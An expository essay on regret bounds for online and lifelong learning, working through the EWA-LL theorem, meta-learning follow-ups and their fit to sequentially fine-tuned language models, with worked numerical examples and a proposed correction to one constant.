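# Regret guarantees when a deployed model is refined task after task, and what a safety guarantee would need

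## What a regret bound says, and how deployed models are refined

Online learning, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies algorithms that predict while they are still learning. The algorithm receives data one item at a time and must respond to each item before it sees the correct answer. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this difference, often for every possible sequence of data. Most such theorems cover a single learning problem. *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (Alquier, Mai and Pontil, 2016) extended them to a learner that meets one problem, or task, after another and carries over what it has learned about how to represent the data. Companies now do something that looks similar with language models when they deploy a model, train it further, and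 deploy the result.

### The protocol and the comparator

The textbook by Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, sets up the problem as a game of T rounds. In round t the learner commits to a choice xₜ. The environment then produces a loss function ℓₜ, which attaches a number to every choice the learner could have made, and the learner pays ℓₜ(xₜ). It uses the feedback to pick xₜ₊₁. In a spam filter, one of the examples that Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, works through, xₜ is the current filter, and the next email with its true label determines the loss. The regret against a fixed choice u is

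Regret(u) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₂) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u) + ℓ₂(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)].

The fixed choice u is the comparator. Nobody needs to know the best u in advance, because it is used only to calculate the regret afterward.

Suppose the correct answer in each of ten rounds is either A or B, and each error adds 1 to the learner's loss. There are two "experts", one who always answers A and one who always answers B. The learner copies whichever expert has made fewer errors so far, and answers A when they are tied.

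| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | A | A | B | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| Learner's answer | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |

The learner makes four errors (rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8). The expert who always answers A makes three and the other makes seven, so total regret is 4 − 3 = 1, or 0.1 per round. Regret is relative to the best expert, so if both experts had been wrong half the time, a learner that was also wrong half the time would have had no regret.

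Copying the leader did well here because the sequence was easy. An opponent who knows the rule can make the learner wrong in all ten rounds by always making the correct answer the one the learner didn't choose. In each round, one of the two experts is right, so the better one makes at most five errors and regret is at least 5. Regret stays at or above half an error per round however long the game runs. Hazan uses this construction to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the errors of the best expert.

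Randomising solves the problem. The learner gives each expert a weight, multiplies the weight by 1 − ε after every error, and follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight. If the best of N experts makes M errors, the learner's expected number of errors is at most (1 + ε)M + (ln N)/ε, which becomes M + 2√(M ln N) with the best choice of ε. The bound on regret is therefore 2√(M ln N). With two experts and M = 3, this is about 2.9. Over ten rounds that is useless, because the bound allows 5.9 errors and coin-flipping makes five on average. Over 1,000 rounds with M = 300, the bound on regret is about 29, so the learner makes at most about 329 errors on average, compared with 500 for coin-flipping. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on regret is only ten times larger, so the bound per round falls from 0.29 to 0.029.

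When total regret grows as √T, regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, which goes to zero. Textbooks call an algorithm "no-regret" when its regret per round has a limit of zero or less against every fixed comparator. The name is misleading, since total regret may keep growing forever.

### Gradient descent and convexity

Most models have adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a short list of experts to choose from. The standard algorithm for such models is online gradient descent. After each round, it moves the parameters a small step, scaled by η, in the direction that would have lowered that round's loss. If the step takes them outside the allowed set, the algorithm moves them to the nearest allowed point.

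Its guarantee needs convex losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For a smooth function this means that the tangent at any point stays on or below the whole graph, so the slope at the learner's current position carries information about a comparator far away. Write D for the largest distance between two allowed points and G for the steepest slope any loss can have. Convexity then gives, in every round,

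‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η[ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u)] + η²G².

Whenever the learner does worse than u, in other words, the update pulls it towards u, apart from a small error term. The squared distance to u starts at D² at most and cannot go below zero, so the learner can do worse than u only so much before the distance runs out. Summing over the rounds gives total regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Orabona sets η = D/(G√T) and arrives at the standard bound:

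total regret ≤ DG√T, and so regret per round ≤ DG/√T.

Halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. If the steps shrink over time, T need not be known beforehand, but the regret bound in Hazan's version is 3/2 times as large. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate in the worst case, even when the losses are random draws from one fixed distribution. When the losses curve upwards everywhere by at least a set amount, total regret grows only like the logarithm of T.

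The training loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so the inequality above fails. The downhill direction at the current weights may lead away from a better setting elsewhere. Gradient descent still often works very well on such networks, but this theorem does not explain why.

### Where the sequence comes from

The argument for gradient descent doesn't depend on who or what produces the losses. But the usefulness of a small regret depends greatly on their source, and the same is true when whole tasks, rather than single losses, arrive in sequence.

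Suppose a company decides in advance to train its model on legal questions, then medical ones, then code, and keeps to that order whatever happens. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call such an environment oblivious, meaning that the loss in each round depends on the current choice and not on earlier ones. Regret then has its plain meaning, because the loss assigned to the comparator is exactly the loss it would have had if the company had used it.

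When tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, past tasks are evidence about future ones, so a bound on average regret converts into a bound on expected loss for new data. Alquier and colleagues use a conversion of this kind to obtain guarantees for a task the learner has not yet seen. The conversion does not hold for an arbitrary fixed sequence of tasks, because the next task may be unlike all the earlier ones.

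Reactive tasks depend on what earlier versions of the model did. The inequality for gradient descent still holds for them, but it is less meaningful. Ordinary regret scores the comparator on the history that the learner's choices created, ignoring how the environment would have responded to the comparator's choices. Arora and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm finds an action that always makes the environment assign a loss of 1 to every option in the next round, and then repeats that action forever. Its regret stops growing because every alternative also has a loss of 1. To fix this, they propose policy regret, which scores the comparator on the history it would itself have produced.

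Deployed language models often belong in the reactive group. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that works through successive jobs in one persistent workspace, while a selector picks a configuration (a prompt and a set of model parameters) before each job. A configuration that takes over midway starts from its predecessor's code, which may differ from what it would have written itself. The feedback is also more limited than in the textbook protocol, because ordinary deployment shows only how well the chosen configuration did. Training on user feedback has the same two features, since users can rate only the answers they were given, and what they ask next depends partly on those answers.

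### How a language model is refined after release

A language model begins as a base model, pre-trained on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller and more specific set of data. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training for the models in ChatGPT: supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. In roughly the first year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to it, each with new post-training.

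Taken literally, that description means each round of post-training starts from the pre-trained base. Other services build on the previous result. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes a feature that starts a new run from an already tuned model or a saved checkpoint of one, and lists keeping a model up to date with new data as one use. Google Cloud says a customer can follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or one round of reinforcement learning with another. Sequential fine-tuning in the strict sense, where each run starts from the previous run's weights, is the practice closest to a learner that moves from task to task. A developer who returns to the base model each time carries over data and methods, but no weights.

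Many runs leave most of the weights alone. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the developer freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is very small. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. For a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, a rank-4 correction has about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. Hu and colleagues reduced a saved GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes this way. One hundred customised versions would then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

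LoRA's small size reduces performance less than one might expect. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which uses "regret" in the everyday sense, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. The two performed equally on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the adapter could store.

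A short proof also shows that the loss is not convex in LoRA's matrices B and A. Changing the sign of both matrices leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged. The midpoint between (B, A) and (−B, −A) is zero, which gives the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered the loss at all, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function.

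Once an adapter exists, the developer can keep one copy of W₀ in a server's memory alongside many adapters and apply the right one to each request. Alternatively, the developer can add BA into W₀, store the sum as the new weights, and start the next run from there. This choice determines how closely the system resembles the one in the theorem.

### Shared and task-specific parts

Alquier and colleagues assume that a good predictor for task t has two parts, fₜ = hₜ ∘ g. The representation g turns raw inputs into features and is common to all tasks. The function hₜ turns features into answers and belongs to task t alone. In image recognition, g might detect fur and ears, while one h separates dogs from other animals and another picks out cats. Within each task a within-task learner fits h to a stream of m examples. Between tasks the algorithm EWA-LL revises its preferences among representations.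 With T now counting tasks, the regret is

The regret is (average loss of the learner over all tasks) − min over g of [(1/T) Σₜ min over hₜ of the average loss of hₜ ∘ g on task t].

The comparator is therefore one representation for the whole sequence, plus the best h for each task. If the loss is convex in the parameters of h, as it is for a linear h on fixed features with a standard convex loss, gradient descent can serve as the within-task learner. Its regret per example is at most BG√(2/m), where B is the limit on the size of those parameters (not LoRA's matrix B) and G is again the steepest slope.

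A server with separate adapters is fairly close to this picture, with the frozen weights corresponding to g and each adapter to an hₜ. Every task keeps its own part, so training the tenth adapter does not change the third. The match is loose because the frozen weights do not improve from task to task, and because an adapter changes the network's inner layers, where convexity no longer holds.

A general assistant that answers every request from one set of weights departs much further from the bound's setting. Once later training runs overwrite the weights, task 3 no longer has its own hₜ. The comparator also becomes unfairly strong when two tasks contain the same inputs but require opposite answers. For example, one client may want every borderline transaction flagged while another wants them all let through. A comparator with a separate h for each client can give both the answers they want.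 If the inputs don't identify the client and both clients send equal numbers of cases, a single set of weights must fail on half of them, and further training cannot bring that regret to zero. A fairer comparator would be the best single set of weights for all the tasks together.

The regret formula also leaves out forgetting, meaning lost performance on earlier tasks. It counts the learner's loss on task 3 only while task 3 is running, but users of a deployed assistant still ask about task 3 during task 9.

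Averaging regret over decisions is a problem for safety because the average can fall while serious errors accumulate. Suppose the comparator never makes a serious error, each serious error adds one unit of regret, and the learner's total regret after T decisions is exactly √T. The learner makes a thousand serious errors in its first million decisions. After a hundred million decisions it has made ten thousand, though its error rate is a tenth of what it was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that the usual goal rests on an implicit assumption that catastrophe is impossible, since it allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as average regret goes to zero.

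Does a regret bound still hold when developers repeatedly refine one non-convex model on tasks that its earlier versions helped to shape? And what would someone have to prove to give the same kind of guarantee about safety, with a stated quantity and comparator?

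## The theorem that carries a single-task bound over to a sequence of tasks

Alquier and colleagues consider a learner that has a set of candidate representations but does not know which will suit the coming tasks. Their algorithm, EWA-LL (exponentially weighted aggregation for lifelong learning), applies the expert-weighting scheme from the previous section, with representations as the experts and a whole task as each round. Their theorem bounds how much the learner loses by not knowing the best representation in advance.

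### How EWA-LL works

Before the first task, the user gives every representation g a starting weight π₁(g), with the weights adding up to 1, and picks a learning rate η. Each task t then goes through the same steps:

1. Draw one representation at random, using the current weights πₜ as probabilities.
2. Run the within-task learner on the task's m examples, with the chosen representation supplying the features.
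3. Find Lₜ(g), the within-task learner's average loss on task t, for every representation g, including those it did not draw. Multiply the weight of each g by exp(−ηLₜ(g)), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

With 16 representations, losses between 0 and 1, and 100 tasks, the recommended η is about 0.47. Suppose representations A and B start with equal weights, and A has an average loss of 0.2 on every task while B has 0.5. A's weight is 1.15 times B's after one task, 4.1 times after ten, and more than a million times after 100. For 10,000 tasks, the recommended η is ten times smaller, so the weights shift more slowly.

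The user can choose any within-task learner, including a different one for each task. Lₜ(g) is an average over the task's examples, so a task with 50 examples counts as much towards the regret as a task with 50,000.

EWA-LL never alters a representation. When the list of candidate representations is finite, refining only means moving probability between candidates that were there from the start. In sequential fine-tuning, by contrast, every run produces weights that were not on any list beforehand.

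### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 has two assumptions. The first is that every Lₜ(g) lies between 0 and some constant C. The second is that the within-task learner has a regret bound of its own, β(g, m), so that

Lₜ(g) ≤ L*ₜ(g) + β(g, m),

where L*ₜ(g) is the average loss on task t of the best task-specific part h in hindsight, given the features from g. For T tasks with m examples each (the paper also allows unequal sizes), the expected average loss of EWA-LL is then at most

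min over ρ of { average over g drawn from ρ of [(1/T) Σₜ L*ₜ(g) + β(g, m)] + KL(ρ, π₁)/(ηT) } + ηC²/8.

The expectation is only over the algorithm's random draws, and the tasks can be any sequence fixed in advance. Here ρ is any probability distribution over representations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ, π₁) measures how far ρ is from the starting weights π₁, and equals ln(1/π₁(g)) when ρ puts all its probability on a single representation g.

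To prove this, write Eₜ for the expected loss on task t, which is the average of Lₜ(g) under the weights πₜ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random quantities with a limited range, gives

Eₜ ≤ −(1/η) ln[Σ_g πₜ(g) exp(−ηLₜ(g))] + ηC²/8.

The sum in square brackets is the total weight left after the multiplication in step 3, before rescaling. Now imagine that the algorithm never rescaled, and let Wₜ be the total weight just before task t. W₁ is 1, and the sum in brackets equals Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ. Adding up the inequalities for all T tasks multiplies these ratios inside the logarithm, and everything cancels except the final total:

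E₁ + … + E_T ≤ −(1/η) ln W_{T+1} + TηC²/8.

If even one representation has done well, W_{T+1} cannot be very small, since it includes that representation's remaining weight. Write S(g) for the total loss L₁(g) + … + L_T(g). Then W_{T+1} is at least π₁(g) exp(−ηS(g)), and so

−(1/η) ln W_{T+1} ≤ S(g) + (1/η) ln(1/π₁(g)).

This is enough for a finite list. In an infinite set, though, a single representation can have a starting weight of zero, which makes the right-hand side infinite. The general proof therefore uses an exact formula:

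−(1/η) ln W_{T+1} = min over ρ of { average of S(g) under ρ + KL(ρ, π₁)/η }.

The formula holds because the expression in braces exceeds the left-hand side by KL(ρ, π_{T+1})/η, which is never negative and is zero when ρ equals the final weights.

So far, the proof works for any within-task learner, as long as the numbers Lₜ(g) stay between 0 and C. Only the last step uses the second assumption. It replaces each Lₜ(g) inside S(g) with L*ₜ(g) + β(g, m) and divides by T, which gives the theorem. Alquier and colleagues describe this substitution by writing that EWA-LL "inherits" the within-task learner's regret bound. The term β doesn't change, so a weak bound within tasks remains just as weak over the whole sequence.

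The proof does not use convexity between tasks, so a representation can be a deep neural network as long as a within-task bound β is available. If the network is frozen and each task gets a new linear layer, the problem within a task is convex for standard losses, and gradient descent has the bound β = BG√(2/m) from the previous section. A company could have this guarantee today if it kept sixteen frozen networks, trained a new linear layer on each of them for every task, and capped the loss.

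### The finite case in numbers

For K representations with equal starting weights, KL(ρ, π₁) is ln K whichever one turns out best. Setting η = (2/C)√(2 ln K/T) balances the two remaining terms, and the bound becomes

expected average loss ≤ min over g of { (1/T) Σₜ L*ₜ(g) + β(g, m) } + C√(ln K/(2T)).

The final term, which we can call the transfer term, is the extra regret from not knowing the best representation at the start. It is the ordinary bound for K experts, with tasks in place of rounds. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives that bound on total regret as √((T/2) ln K) for convex losses between 0 and 1.

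Take K = 16, losses between 0 and 1, and gradient descent within tasks with B = G = 1.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Transfer term | Within-task term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.527 | 0.100 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.218 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.118 | 0.010 | 0.128 |

With a hundred times as many tasks, the transfer term is ten times smaller, but the within-task term stays at 0.1 because the learner must still fit a new h to 200 examples in each task. The sum therefore can't fall below 0.1, however many tasks there are. If each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o counts as one task, as in the first row, the transfer term alone is more than half the full range of the loss, so the bound guarantees very little.

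The number of representations matters much less. Increasing it from 16 to a million raises the transfer term at T = 100 only from 0.118 to 0.263.

As with any regret bound, the regret can be small even when the loss is large, which happens here if none of the sixteen representations suits the tasks. The theorem doesn't assume that the tasks are related, but how related they are determines how good the comparator is.

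### A faster rate within tasks, and a corrected constant

For some losses the within-task term shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. A loss ℓ is ζ₀-exp-concave if exp(−ζ₀ℓ) is a concave function of the prediction, and squared error on a bounded range has this property. If the set H of task-specific functions is finite and the within-task learner averages their predictions using exponential weights, Corollary 3.3 gives a within-task term of ζ₀ ln|H|/m.

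That constant is inverted. The standard result, given in *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) and *Robust Online Classification* (2023), bounds total regret by ln|H|/ζ₀, or ln|H|/(ζ₀m) per example. The proof is the telescoping argument above with exp-concavity in place of Hoeffding's inequality, which removes the error term ηC²/8.

Rescaling the loss confirms that the standard formula is right. Multiplying every loss by 100 must multiply the regret by 100, and divides ζ₀ by 100. The standard formula then grows by a factor of 100, as the regret does, while the printed one shrinks by the same factor.

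The paper also makes a smaller mistake in the value of ζ₀ for squared error. For predictions and answers between −B and B, it gives 1/(8B), but the correct value is 1/(8B²). *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* allows values up to 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1, and stretching that interval to length 2B divides the value by 4B². The two values of ζ₀ agree when B = 1, but the correct within-task term is still 64 times the printed one. With ten functions and 200 examples, it is 0.092 instead of 0.0014. This is still much better than the 0.30 that the general bound gives for losses of this size, and the correction doesn't affect the 1/m rate, which the paper presents as an improvement on earlier work.

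With the right constant, one can also work out when transfer is worth having. A learner could ignore the earlier tasks altogether and run exponential weights over all K × |H| combinations of g and h, starting again on each task. Its regret is at most (ln|H| + ln K)/(ζ₀m), and its comparator is stronger, since the best g may differ from task to task. EWA-LL replaces (ln K)/(ζ₀m) with C√(ln K/(2T)), which is smaller only if

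T > (Cζ₀m)²/(2 ln K).

For squared error between 0 and 1 and 16 representations, this means more than 18 tasks when each has 20 examples, and more than 1,803 tasks when each has 200. Alquier and colleagues say that their rates justify transfer when m is very small. A developer who fine-tunes a few times a year on large datasets has few tasks with many examples each, so the theory favours learning each task from scratch.

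### Learning a dictionary

The paper's main example with infinitely many representations is dictionary learning. A matrix D, the dictionary, turns each d-dimensional input into k features, and each task has its own linear predictor on those features. The columns of D have length 1, and their starting distribution is uniform over all directions. With gradient descent within tasks, the regret is at most

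(C/4)√(kd/T)(ln T + 7) + BΦ/√T + BΦ√(2k/m),

where Φ is the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes.

No single dictionary has positive weight here, so the proof spreads ρ over all dictionaries whose columns are within a distance c of the best one's. The average loss under ρ is then within BΦc of the best dictionary's. A smaller c reduces this gap but raises the KL term, which is at most kd ln(1/c) + 3kd. Setting c = 1/√T gives the bound.

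Alquier and colleagues tested EWA-LL on artificial data with k = 2, d = 5, T = 150 and m = 100. They drew a true dictionary at random, gave each task its own random coefficients, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared EWA-LL with an "oracle" that knew the true dictionary and had to learn only the coefficients. The oracle's cumulative loss jumped at the start of each task and levelled off once it had found the new coefficients, usually within a few examples. After a few tasks, EWA-LL's cumulative loss ran parallel to the oracle's, which means that EWA-LL had learned the dictionary and was adding almost no more loss than the oracle.

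The bound is too loose to explain this success. With all its constants set to 1, its three terms for these values of k, d, T and m are 0.78, 0.08 and 0.20, which sum to 1.06, but no loss can exceed 1. A sharper version for inputs spread evenly in all directions only lowers the sum to 0.99. Even for a dictionary with just ten entries, the first term needs about 20,000 tasks to fall below 0.1. The algorithm did far better than its worst-case guarantee, but on data constructed to have a shared dictionary. The simulation did not test tasks that share less.

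The simulation also exposed the computational problem. Nobody can calculate a weight for every possible dictionary, so the program used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to sample dictionaries approximately in proportion to their weights. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the current dictionary and always accepts it if it lowers the total loss on all tasks so far. If the change raises the loss, the algorithm accepts it with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the increase. To calculate the total loss for each proposed dictionary, the program has to run the within-task learner again on every earlier task.

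With ten proposals after each task, that comes to about 11.3 million example-by-example updates for a dataset of 15,000 examples. The number of updates grows with the square of the number of tasks. Alquier and colleagues also tried a single proposal per task, which was ten times faster and still learned the dictionary, but it needed more tasks. They say there is "absolutely no theoretical justification" for this shortcut.

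### Averaging predictions instead of drawing one representation

Theorem 3.1 bounds an expected loss, so the loss from an unlucky draw can exceed the bound. When the loss is a convex function of the prediction, the learner can avoid this randomness by running every representation and predicting the average of their answers, weighted by πₜ. By convexity, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the weighted average of the losses, so the bound of Theorem 3.1 applies to the loss the learner actually suffers.

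This is a much weaker requirement than convexity in a network's weights. Squared error is convex in the prediction, whatever produced the prediction.

The difficulty is again the amount of computation. When the set of representations is infinite, the learner can average N representations drawn from πₜ. This adds C√(ln(T/δ)/(2N)) to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With T = 100, δ = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1, the learner must run about 38,000 representations in parallel to keep the added term to 0.01.

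### What the theorem needs, and why a large model can't provide it

Some of the requirements are easy to meet. Losses must be bounded. Language models usually train on an unbounded loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token, but a developer can cap that loss or measure an error rate instead. The algorithm must also know where one task ends and the next begins, which is simple if each task is a separate training run.

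A fixed set of representations is a harder condition to meet. Fine-tuning can end at almost any setting of the trainable weights, so the set would have to contain all those settings. The rank-4 LoRA correction to one GPT-3 weight matrix from the previous section has about 98,000 trainable numbers. If that correction were the shared representation and each number could take only two values, K would be 2^98,000, which has about 29,500 digits.

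The bound depends on K only through ln K, so the transfer term would fall below 0.1 after about 3.4 million tasks, which is still far too many for any developer. The logarithm reduces the data the learner needs but not the computation. Step 3 is infeasible because it needs the loss of every representation on every task, which means K training runs per task.

Sampling a few representations, as in the simulation, avoids the K training runs but requires the developer to keep all past data and train on it again for every new proposal. A short list of models needs no stored data, since the K current weights already summarise the past, but the developer can only choose among those models and can't improve any of them.

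The last requirement is that the learner have a separate part that it fits from scratch on each task. A general assistant with a single set of weights has no such part.

### Learning a starting point by gradient descent

Alquier and colleagues ended their paper by calling the extension to more efficient algorithms, including fully gradient-based ones, perhaps the most fundamental open question. Several papers took it up in 2019. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Denevi (2019) wrote that a good method should not have to memorise earlier data, should run in a reasonable time, and should do no worse than learning each task separately when the tasks are unrelated. Most of the new methods replaced the list of representations with a vector of numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

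Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, carry over the starting point of gradient descent. In EWA-LL with gradient descent, each task's parameters start from zero. Suppose they start from some vector φ instead. For convex losses with slope at most G, the total regret on a task is at most

‖θ*ₜ − φ‖²/(2η) + ηG²m,

where θ*ₜ is the task's best parameter setting in hindsight and η is now the step size within the task. Once the task is over, the learner can calculate θ*ₜ and see how good φ was. The squared distance is a convex function of φ, so choosing φ for each new task is itself an ordinary online learning problem. The simplest solution is to start each task from the average of all the earlier θ*. This takes no more memory after ten thousand tasks than after ten.

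EWA-LL leaves the within-task bound fixed, whereas this method reduces it. Let V be the root-mean-square distance of the tasks' best parameters from their average. After many tasks, with the best step size, the formula above gives a regret per example of about GV√(2/m), which is the earlier within-task term with V in place of B. For m = 200 and G = 1, the term is still 0.1 if V = 1, but only 0.01 if V = 0.1. If the tasks are unrelated, the bound is at most a constant factor worse than the bound for learning each task separately.

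Finding the right step size requires knowing V, which depends on tasks that haven't arrived yet. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019), a second paper by the same group, removes this requirement by learning V along the way. It extends the same idea to any settings the within-task learner has, treating the learner's regret bound as a loss and choosing the settings to minimise it. *Meta-strategy for Learning Tuning Parameters with Guarantees* (2021) does the same for the starting point and step size.

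Adding more tasks cannot bring the regret to zero. The comparator in these papers refits all its parameters to each task. The first paper proves a matching lower bound, showing that an adversary can force an average total regret of GD*√m/4 per task even if all the θ*ₜ lie in a ball of diameter D*.

Khodak and colleagues tested whether real tasks cluster in this way. They built 812 text-classification tasks, where the goal is to identify which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence comes from, and solved them with logistic regression, a convex method. The parameters could lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1, but with 32 examples per class, the best ones lay in a region of radius 0.32. Since the bound is proportional to V/√m, the smaller radius lowers it about as much as having ten times as many examples per task would.

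The theory does not cover neural networks, where the learner generally can't find θ*ₜ. Khodak and colleagues note that finding even a local optimum is infeasible when there are many tasks. They still tested one of the theory's suggestions, that better estimates of each task's optimum should help later tasks. Using more examples per training task improved results on two image benchmarks, Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet. Taking more gradient steps also helped on Omniglot, but going beyond eight steps made results worse on Mini-ImageNet. Gradient methods therefore run well on deep networks, but without a proven guarantee. EWA-LL's theorem still holds for these networks, but nobody can run the algorithm at that scale.

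The comparator in *Online Meta-Learning* (Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2019) is easier to match. It takes one gradient step on each task from the single starting point that is best in hindsight. The paper's algorithm, follow the meta leader, starts each task from the point that would have been best for all the tasks so far. Its total regret grows like ln T, so regret per task goes to zero. Khodak and colleagues object that a learner can match this comparator and still do badly if one step from the best starting point isn't enough to learn a task.

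The proof also requires stronger assumptions. Each loss must curve upwards by at least a set amount everywhere, and neither its slope nor its curvature may change too abruptly. Under these conditions, if the gradient step is small enough, the loss after the step is still convex in the starting point, so the standard theory applies. The algorithm keeps all past data and needs more computation with every task.

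Finn and colleagues ran their experiments on neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. On 56 variants of a digit-recognition task, with different colours, sizes and rotations, their method needed less and less data for each new variant. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one version of the method shared all the features between tasks and adapted only the last layer, which is the h∘g structure that EWA-LL assumes. This version learned less efficiently than the one that adapted every layer, and it appeared to lack the capacity to do well on all the tasks. A common representation with a new linear part for each task may therefore be too weak a comparator, in which case a small regret against it would be a weaker guarantee.

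Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, learn a common vector and penalise each task's parameters for moving away from it. Their method stores no earlier examples. It assumes linear predictors and tasks drawn independently from one distribution. It outperforms learning each task separately when the tasks' best parameters vary little compared with their overall size. In *Online-Within-Online Meta-Learning* (Denevi, Stamos and colleagues, 2019), the shared part can also be a linear feature map. Of these methods, this one is closest to the original problem of learning a representation, and its error bound does not require randomly drawn tasks.

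More recently, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) returns to a shared representation and widens the class of models to include very general kinds of functions. It bounds the number of examples a learner needs in terms of a new complexity measure, the task-eluder dimension. Its algorithm repeatedly fits one representation to the data of several tasks by minimising the training loss. For a large network, the computational difficulty returns, because no known method is guaranteed to find that minimum.

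*Meta-LinEXP3* (2026) extends the approach to learners that see only the loss of the action they chose, which is closer to what a deployed model's developer observes. It requires each task's losses to be fixed before the task begins. More tasks help only if they share a predictable structure, and total regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks if they are unrelated.

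## Theory for dependent tasks and changing losses

The regret theorem for EWA-LL does not require independent tasks. The tasks can be copies of each other, get steadily harder, or come from an adversary who wants the learner to fail. Alquier and colleagues prove another theorem in the same paper that does require independence, so it is easy to confuse the two.

The regret theorem covers only the tasks that the learner has already met. An appendix to the paper gives a similar bound for fresh examples from those same tasks, if the examples within each task are drawn independently from that task's distribution. An adversary may still choose the distributions. The guarantee is weak. For classifiers with a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how flexible a class of functions is) of 10, 100 tasks, 20,000 examples per task and 95% confidence, the within-task term alone is 0.81 on a loss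 that runs from 0 to 1.

### From regret to a new task

A developer usually wants to know how the model will do on the next task. Theorem 6.1 answers this under an extra assumption: each task is an independent draw from one fixed distribution Q, called the environment, and so is the new task. Examples within a task are also independent draws. The learner runs EWA-LL on T tasks, saves the representation it used for each, and picks one of them at random. It then runs the within-task learner on m examples of the new task and picks one of the m resulting versions of h at random. With K representations, its expected loss on another example from the new task is at most

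min over g of { average over tasks from Q of the best h's expected loss + β(g, m) } + C√(ln K/(2T)).

The added terms are the same as in the regret bound. With 16 representations, 100 tasks and 200 examples per task, they again come to 0.218.

The proof replaces the new task with task t. EWA-LL chooses its representation for task t using only tasks 1 to t − 1. Task t and the new task both come from Q, and neither has influenced that choice, so the representation has the same expected loss on both. Averaging over t turns the expected loss on the new task into the learner's average loss on the old tasks, which the regret theorem bounds. The same argument works for examples within a task. The bound can then use the best representation for Q in place of the best one for the observed tasks, because the one chosen in hindsight has, on average, a loss on those tasks that is no higher.

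The guarantee applies to a representation chosen at random from those saved, whereas a developer would normally deploy the latest. *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (2020) points out that this random choice can require keeping every version in memory. Khodak and colleagues instead use the average of all the versions when the loss is convex in the parameters, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

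The swap also fails if the shared part has already been updated on data from the current task. *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* gives an "aggressive" algorithm that updates the shared part after every example. Its regret bound is better than that of the version that updates only at the end of each task, but the paper does not convert it into a guarantee for new tasks.

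The swap fails under drift even when the algorithm waits. Suppose there are two representations, A and B, and 200 tasks. A has an average loss of 0.2 on the first 100 tasks and 0.5 on the last 100, while B has the reverse. With equal starting weights and the recommended η of 0.167, EWA-LL has an expected loss of 0.24 per task over the first 100. If all the tasks came independently from one distribution, a representation chosen at random from the first 100 saved would have the same expected loss on task 101. With the drift, that random choice has an expected loss of 0.46 on task 101, because most of the saved representations are A.

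### Weaker assumptions than independence

Pentina and Lampert's *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) relates the expected loss on a future task to the average loss on observed tasks, but only for independent tasks from one environment. Their later paper, *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (2015), replaces independence with two weaker assumptions.

In the first extension, the environment stays fixed but the tasks may depend on each other. One example is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where two games with the same player are related. If the tasks can be divided into w sets whose members are independent of each other, the uncertainty about the environment shrinks like √(w/n) instead of √(1/n), where n is the number of tasks. With w = 5, a hundred tasks therefore reduce the uncertainty about as much as 20 independent ones.

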